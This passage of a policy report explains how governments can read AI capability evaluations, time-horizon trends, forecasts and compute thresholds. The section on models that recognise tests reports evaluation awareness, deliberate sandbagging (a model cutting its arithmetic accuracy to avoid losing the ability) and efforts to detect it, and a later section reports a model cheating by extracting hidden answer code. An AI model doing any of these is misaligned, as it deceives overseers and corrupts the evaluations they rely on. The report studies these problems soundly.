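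Zero Energy also shows how quickly a test can become saturated, meaning that the best models all score too highly for it to separate them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Twelve successes out of 12 give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 74 to 100 per cent for the success rate. If next year's model also succeeds every time, the range won't show whether it is slightly or vastly better, except perhaps through its speed and cost.

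The institute said its Zero Energy results showed the models' minimum capabilities. That is fair in one respect, since a larger budget or better tools might have improved the results. But the test was also easier than the institute had intended, because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, and the testers had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well with their simulation.

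### Models that recognise a test

Test results are also less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published an experiment with OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The researchers trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. After the training, the rate of covert action in tests of OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert action. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

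Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, by asking which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.8 means that a model given one transcript of each kind would rate the test as more test-like about 80 per cent of the time. The newest model from each of the three major developers did better than its predecessors.

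This shows what models can recognise when asked directly, but not how often they notice unprompted or whether they act on it. The evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behaved much the same even when they remarked that they were being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

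If a model can tell that it is being tested, that is probably a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. In a hacking exercise, for example, the model still has to hack the network to pass. But it could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2024 Apollo Research experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on a multiplication test fell from 99 to 34 per cent when it was told that developers would remove its arithmetic ability if it did too well. The researchers set up this conflict deliberately, so the result shows that a model can sandbag, but not how often models do so in ordinary evaluations.

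Sandbagging is hard to detect. In 2025 UK AISI tested ten detection methods in an "auditing game", in which one team trained some models to underperform and another tried to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably. Briefly training the suspect models on correct answers restored their hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement alone was not proof. A government can use this method only if it has permission to retrain the model.

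### From a test score to a real laboratory

Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to what people can do with a model. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* says that testing cyber defence in artificial environments gives only a limited understanding of real-world use. In biology, researchers have directly measured the difference between how models score on tests and what people can do with them.

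By 2025, frontier models were outperforming experts on some benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models would help beginners in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers.

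The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The people assessing the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

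Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

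The trial is better evidence against a very large benefit from AI than against a modest one, and it does not show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 per cent interval for the main result runs from a success rate with AI about a quarter of the rate without it to one 2.6 times as high. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

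The trial also tested the models of mid-2025. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those in the AI group never uploaded an image. Models have improved considerably since, and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as a worst case. In other ways, participants had an easier job than a real attacker would, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

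UK AISI has reported a larger effect on a different measure. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports the institute's finding that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. Both findings can be true, since someone may have a workable plan but lack the skill to carry it out. A government assessing the danger needs to measure both how much AI helps people plan and how much it helps them carry out the plan.

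### When a result is fit for policy

Officials who want to rely on a score should first confirm that the questions are private and that someone has checked the answers. Even a government's questions pass through a company's computers when they are sent to its API, so the EU's power to make companies turn off logging during an evaluation helps keep them private. Private tests are harder for outsiders to check, so a testing body might publish a few examples and let independent experts inspect the rest in confidence.

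Officials should also see the number of runs and the result's margin of error. How many runs they need depends on the decision. A few may be enough to justify a warning that a model can do something dangerous, but a claim that it can't, or that one model is safer than another, needs many more. At a success rate near 30 per cent, a margin of error of 10 percentage points either way requires about 80 runs.

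A score also needs to be reported with the compute budget, the tools the model had, the number of answers it could submit and whether its safeguards were on. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of compute budgets, and comparing old and new models at the same budgets. Otherwise, a minister might conclude that a new model is more capable when it scored higher only because it was given more compute.

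More than one tester should examine the most important models, preferably with separately designed tasks. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. UK AISI later found that the model could take over a hardened network every time. The difference may come from the testers' definitions of "hardened", their budgets or the misconfigured router. Until the two compare their set-ups, a government should be cautious about telling well-defended organisations that they are safe or unsafe.

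## How do test results become a trend or a forecast?

A test result describes one model at one time, and a year later the test may be too easy for new models. To follow progress over several years, researchers need a scale that outlasts any single test.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known scale measures a task by how long it takes a person. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses it to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking a particular type of file from a list of four, takes a person three seconds. Another, which takes eight hours, is to speed up a program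 for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to one very slow person. Researchers estimated how long the other tasks would take. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked the results.

Models succeed less often on longer tasks. For each model, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve of success against the logarithm of task length:

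p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The parameter h is the 50 per cent time horizon, because p(t) is one half when t equals h. The horizon at any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Suppose a model has h = 2 hours and β = 1. Its chance of completing a task is 50 per cent for a two-hour task, 20 per cent for an eight-hour task and 80 per cent for a half-hour task. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. The gap is usually wider for real models. Kwa and colleagues found 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizons, and METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are about 12 hours at 50 per cent and 70 minutes at 80 per cent. The 50 per cent horizon may matter more to an attacker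 who can keep trying, while a tax office that needs dependable work should look at the 80 per cent horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

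Like new hires, the people METR timed also knew little about each project beforehand. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained METR's own software to fix the same problems. A model with an eight-hour horizon may therefore do much less than an experienced employee does in a day.

### From horizons to a doubling time

If the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line over time, the horizon is growing exponentially, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That 5.3-fold increase is about 2.4 doublings, or one roughly every 3.7 months. METR instead fits a line through all the models that were at the frontier when they were released. In 2025 this gave a doubling time of 207 days, with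 a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days.

The answer depends heavily on where the line starts. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth has been faster in recent years on either set of tasks. But the new tasks also shortened the post-2024 doubling time from 109 to 89 days, even though the models were largely the same. Estimates for two old versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the line steeper. (The figures since 2019 hardly differ, partly because METR reused its old results for the earliest models.)

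The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. If METR chooses tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon looks too long, but the trend line keeps much the same slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by allowing for errors in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, while a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The analysis is a pseudonymous forum post and AI wrote most of its code, so it needs independent checking. It also doesn't rule out that the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, which could bias the doubling time.

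Some doublings are also harder to achieve than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute that measured horizons had grown exponentially.

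### Running out of long tasks

METR's estimates are weakest for the newest models, which matter most to governments. Its enlarged collection had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. None was longer than 30 hours.

With so few long tasks, technical choices affect the estimates more. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a mistake that made its curves slightly too flat. The correction cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. The method can also behave strangely near its limit. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the better results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper and it reached 50 per cent sooner. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the horizon to about 7 hours. METR thought the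 choice of tasks was a larger source of error, often a factor of two in either direction.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

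| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper end of the middle interval is almost six years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals, so it was using the trend in place of a measurement that the trend should have been based on.

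METR introduced longer, more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

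### One scale from many benchmarks

Another approach avoids human timings altogether. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by Epoch, combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Like METR's method, it draws on item response theory, a set of statistical techniques for estimating a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest form:

log-odds of success = slope × (ability − difficulty)

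METR uses the time a task takes humans as a proxy for its difficulty. Epoch estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' results, treating it as hard if strong models fail it, which allows comparisons between models that took different tests. Suppose model A scores 80 per cent on an old benchmark and 10 per cent on a new one, while model B has taken only the new one and scores 40 per cent. B's odds of success on the new benchmark are six times A's (2 to 3, compared with 1 to 9). If the odds rise with capability at the same rate on both benchmarks, B's odds on the old one should also be six times A's. A's are 4 to 1, so B's would be 24 to 1, which means a score of 96 per cent.

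Epoch can therefore add new benchmarks as old ones become too easy, which makes the index less dependent on a few long tasks. But the result is harder to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. A minister can picture an eight-hour job more easily than a ten-point rise on a scale with arbitrary units. Faults in the benchmarks, such as wrong answers and leaked questions, also affect the index. Its main use for a government is to show whether progress across many tests has sped up or slowed down.

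### The British government's own series

UK AISI calculates time horizons for hacking from its narrower cyber tasks, not its practice networks. It concentrates on the 80 per cent horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend did not depend on one unusual result. The institute then tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both were well above the trend line. In May the institute said it was unclear whether these results were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

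The institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, compared with 100 million on its practice networks. The limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do. Without it, these models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks lasting eight hours or more on every attempt. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the series, like METR's, is close to the longest horizon it can measure.

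The institute also calculated from METR's data that 80 per cent horizons for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. This is some reassurance, because METR uses different tasks and a slightly different selection of models. But the two series share many models and use a similar method, so they could have the same errors.

Some of these qualifications were missing when the figures reached the public. The ministers' April letter gave a four-month doubling time for frontier capabilities in general, but the figure appears to come from the institute's measure of cyber tasks, which provides no direct evidence about biology, persuasion or a frontier model's many other capabilities.

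### The cost of a late finding

A doubling time lets a government work out how quickly its information goes out of date. If the trend continues, the frontier horizon grows by this factor while a finding makes its way to a decision:

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

| Age of the finding | Doubling every 196 days | Every four months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
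| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 12 months | 3.6 | 8 | 17 |

Suppose an official reads a year-old report that the best model has a two-hour horizon. The best model's horizon would now be about 7, 16 or 34 hours, depending on which doubling time is right. A month's delay matters much less than which doubling time is right, but with a year's delay both matter a great deal.

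Testing is only part of the delay. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, but officials may also have to negotiate access, write up the findings, clear them for release and get a minister to read them. Preparing a new test can take longer than all of this. UK AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy network. If the frontier horizon doubled every four months, it would have grown by a factor of 2.4 over that period.

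The calculation applies to the length of tasks like those tested. A horizon eight times as long doesn't make a model eight times as dangerous, and there is no comparable doubling time for how much AI helps a beginner in a laboratory.

### Extending the line

The simplest forecast assumes that the trend will continue. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues used this method to estimate when a model would reach a 50 per cent horizon of a working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, but they thought a model could get there in 2027 or late 2026 if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued.

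In a newer version of the calculation, the horizon starts at Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and has to double another 3.8 times to reach 167 hours. That happens in January 2027 if the doubling time is 89 days, in May 2027 if it is four months, and in February 2028 if it is 196 days. If the 12-hour figure is wrong by a factor of two, each date moves by one doubling time.

Published forecasts often look more precise than they are because their margins of error leave out some sources of uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software industry, extends METR's trend to tasks of up to 2,000 hours, about a working year. Its ranges reflect which models are in the sample but ignore uncertainty about METR's tasks. It also follows METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours, so the strongest models have no effect on the trend line. Kwa and colleagues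 said most of their own uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether it would hold for real work, neither of which their interval covered.

A government can also ask a panel of experts to estimate dates or probabilities and take the median. Panels can consider factors that a fitted line leaves out, such as a chip shortage or a new law, and can answer questions for which no benchmark exists. But the members mostly see the same public test results, and a median can hide strong disagreement.

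Several recent forecasts, by experts and by extrapolation, have been too low:

- Applying the 207-day doubling time to the two-hour horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, gives about five and a half hours for February 2026. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6.
- Researchers using data up to April 2026 expected the horizon of models that answer without writing out their reasoning to pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the test was nearly too easy to tell.
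- The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI development by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was that progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

These three cases suggest that officials should not treat an expert's cautious estimate as the safe assumption. They don't prove that the next forecast will also be too low. People are more likely to write about a forecast that underestimated progress, and none of the three is a systematic record of how a panel performed.

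### Will the trend continue?

Part of the argument for a slowdown is that money and computing power are limited. Developers improved their models quickly by spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and learns from whether it succeeded. They could increase that spending many times over only while it was a small share of the total. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January figures, therefore predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The results so far don't show a clear slowdown, but the period the prediction covers has another year left.

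The horizon could instead grow faster than the present trend implies if AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors. METR examined Anthropic's internal data this autumn and saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times.

The deeper disagreement is over whether the trend line describes useful work at all. METR's original tasks come with clear instructions and a program that marks the answer, whereas an employee often has to work out what the problem is and whether anyone is satisfied with the solution. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and criticises METR for basing its estimates of how long they take humans on a very small, biased sample of its peers.

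In November, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the trend in METR's chart with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that models could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of the chart predicted. This evidence is important because it comes from actual work, but it covers only four months at one company. Employees may also give a better model harder jobs, which would hold down its success rate.

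Kwa and colleagues offer some evidence against Naam's view. They rated their tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but their rate of improvement was similar to that on the cleaner tasks. If that pattern holds, models' performance on real work lags behind their benchmark results by a roughly constant amount of time. If Naam is right, that lag is growing, and a government that plans around METR's trend line will expect economic changes too early. Its forecasts might still be right for hacking, where a computer can often check whether an attack has worked.

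### When results leave the trend line

UK AISI's two outliers show how hard it is to interpret a sudden jump. Officials should first check whether the compute budget or the tasks changed, since new tasks alone can make progress appear to accelerate, as METR's January update showed. They can then look for a similar jump in a series that uses different tasks.

If the jump survives those checks, a government can conclude that its old doubling time is no longer a safe basis for planning. It can retest sooner, start building harder tests and ask the developer what changed. Two models are enough to justify those steps, but not to establish a new doubling time. Officials also can't use the jump to predict when AI will reach a particular level of danger or how it will perform against well-defended systems.

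Finding out why progress has sped up takes information from inside the company. METR examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It had access to data on training, compute and unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that, on a benchmark index Anthropic uses, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but said that figure was highly uncertain.

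Outsiders can't fully check this explanation, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

The acceleration was also harder to see from outside Anthropic. thezvi points out that someone who saw only public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Adding Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend.

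An apparent slowdown is just as hard to interpret, because progress may really have slowed, a company may have kept its best model for internal use, or the models may have reached the test's maximum score. Officials would need harder tasks and access to unreleased models to tell which explanation is right.

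## What do reasoning models change?

Measured progress has been faster since 2024, and UK AISI dates the current trend in models' hacking ability from the arrival of reasoning models late that year. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of intermediate text, often called a chain of thought, before it answers. It can use more or less computation on a problem, so its scores depend on the tester's budget, and its training compute is a weaker guide to what it can do. The chain of thought is also useful evidence for evaluators, but it is less reliable in recent models.

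### How developers make and run reasoning models

OpenAI introduced o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, o1's performance improved consistently with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a similar model in *DeepSeek-R1*.

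DeepSeek first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, without showing it any human examples of reasoning. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, the company started with an ordinary pre-trained model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check, by comparing them with a known solution or running the code. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, according to lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026). The program rewarded answers that were correct and in the right format, and the training algorithm compared each reward with the others in the group:

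advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The algorithm then made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and right answers earn one point while wrong ones earn zero. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the comparison provides no training signal. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that are hard but not impossible for the current model.

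R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training as its accuracy rose, but they were hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this in the full R1, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with training on good examples and added a reward for sticking to one language. It extended reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers only in the last stage, using a second neural network to predict which responses people would prefer.

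Whoever runs a trained model can let it write for longer, or have it attempt the same problem several times and select an answer. Taking the most common answer raised the score of Minerva, an older Google model, from 33.6 to 50.3 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, but the gains stopped before 100 attempts. This method fails when the most common answer is wrong. If a program can check the answers, the model needs only one correct attempt.

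### Reading a score at two budgets

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart plotting the model's score on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, against inference compute. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the score rose from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent as compute increased a hundredfold. An official testing o1 could therefore have reported either score, depending on the compute budget. The chart's compute axis had no numbers, so outsiders couldn't tell how much compute either score required.

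A government that wants to warn people about misuse should report the score at the largest budget a serious attacker could afford, state that budget and say whether the score was still rising. Reporting only the 20 per cent figure would be falsely reassuring. For tracking a trend over several years, the score at a fixed budget is more useful, and UK AISI uses a fixed budget for its time horizons for hacking.

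A model tested with a small token budget can appear much less capable than it is. UK AISI found that models solved about 8 per cent of its narrow cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent.

Token counts also need converting into money. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* developer page lists $50 per million output tokens but $1 per million input tokens that the system has already stored. At these standard rates, 100 million tokens could cost from $100 to $5,000, depending on the mix.

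A model's "reasoning effort" setting is not a reliable guide to cost either. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 17.5 per cent for $38,166 at low effort and 62.7 per cent for $26,098 at maximum effort. Maximum effort probably cost less because the model wasted fewer moves. With a different scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions), which preserved the model's reasoning between requests, Astra scored 98 per cent for $21,298 even at low effort. A curve of score against cost therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold.

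### Why training compute says less about ability

OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). But GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

Until reasoning models arrived, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch roughly estimates that the new post-training techniques let them cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now build an equally capable model with $20 million and $2 million. An official comparing the two models' training compute would wrongly conclude that the first was far more capable.

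Some of this saving was temporary. Epoch cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. Epoch thought such growth couldn't last much more than a year, and expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Training compute could then become a better guide to capabilities again, as long as officials count the compute used for reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

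Distillation causes a more lasting problem. A developer has a strong model write out solutions, then trains a smaller one to imitate them. For example, pre-training a smaller model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula, about a quarter of the EU threshold. Training it on 800,000 solutions of 10,000 tokens each adds only about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.05 per cent. This training may greatly improve the model while hardly changing its compute total. Epoch asks whether the total should include the compute that trained the larger model.

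Distillation is also one reason abilities spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concluded that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year, partly through open models that run on a personal computer. A government that watches only large training runs would miss this spread.

### Should governments keep compute thresholds?

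The best argument for keeping training compute thresholds is that extra inference compute can't easily make up for less training compute. MIRI, a US research non-profit, found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that models trained with more compute scored higher at any inference budget. Making up for a tenfold cut in training compute took about 25 times as much inference compute. If that relationship held, a hundredfold cut would require about 630 times as much. In practice, the weaker model might never catch up, because scores level off. Making up for less training compute also took more inference compute on the harder, longer tasks that governments worry about most.

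Thresholds also work before training starts, when there is no model to test, and they spare most small developers from reporting.

Critics can reply that a fixed threshold loses its meaning as methods improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that algorithmic improvements make a fixed level of ability 3.2 times cheaper to run each year, and considers this close to the rate for pre-training. If training improves that quickly, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about 10^24 in two years. The estimate's 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8 times a year, which puts the compute needed in two years between about 2 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and so cover more developers, or accept that dangerous abilities will appear below it.

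A threshold also doesn't account for improvements after release. MIRI raises the concern that developers could use extra inference to make a deployed model more capable, or to generate high-quality training data for a better successor.

Replacing compute with test results would bring the law closer to what governments care about. But the results come late, and officials would still need a way to choose which models to test. Using company revenue instead would cover every model from a large developer but miss a small company with a strong distilled model.

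For now, governments should probably keep compute thresholds as a first filter, with early notice and testing for models above the threshold. They should not treat a model as safe just because it falls below. The EU's rules already allow the Commission to designate models below its threshold as posing systemic risk. Regularly testing the strongest small open-weight models, whatever their training compute, would also help.

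### How far the gains reach

Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and code. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, compared benchmark scores with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how much progress came from spending more on inference. Roughly half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, was associated with higher spending. The share was much smaller on AIME (mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (software). Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may explain the difference, because it can improve a model without making it more expensive to run. The software result rests on only 21 data points and a benchmark with known faults.

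It is less clear how well these gains transfer to fields without checkable answers. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks across 55 fields, 13.1 points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This self-reported result is evidence of broad ability, but it doesn't show that practice in mathematics made the model better at other work. In its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, its next flagship, OpenAI credits both "targeted training for professional environments" and better computer use.

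In METR's recent tests, models did worse on tasks that required judgement, which also suggests that transfer is incomplete. Governments shouldn't infer from a high mathematics score that a model gives good advice on laboratory work or policy. They need to test those abilities separately.

### What inference costs, and for how long

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that reasoning models impose a lasting cost. According to Epoch, he thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, which users have to pay for every time.

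Ord also thinks reinforcement learning itself gives poor returns. On OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score by about 60 points, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it by about 33. Gaining 60 points from reinforcement learning would therefore take roughly two successive increases of that size, or 10,000 times as much compute.

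Epoch agrees that new abilities often come with long outputs, but doubts the 10,000 figure because it comes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis, and because newer training algorithms may do much better. Epoch also points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Scoring about 27 per cent on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds in eight months.

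Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that models use more compute partly because they now complete larger tasks. A person would also charge more for a larger job, so a rising cost per task doesn't by itself mean that AI is becoming uneconomic.

Gundlach and colleagues found evidence for parts of both arguments. They found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the most cost-effective models, while the price of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18. Better algorithms accounted for about a threefold fall each year, and cheaper hardware and competition for the rest. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest.

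For a government, this means that an ability may first be affordable only to rich companies and states, then spread. The time it has to prepare is roughly:

years = log(price now ÷ affordable price) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)

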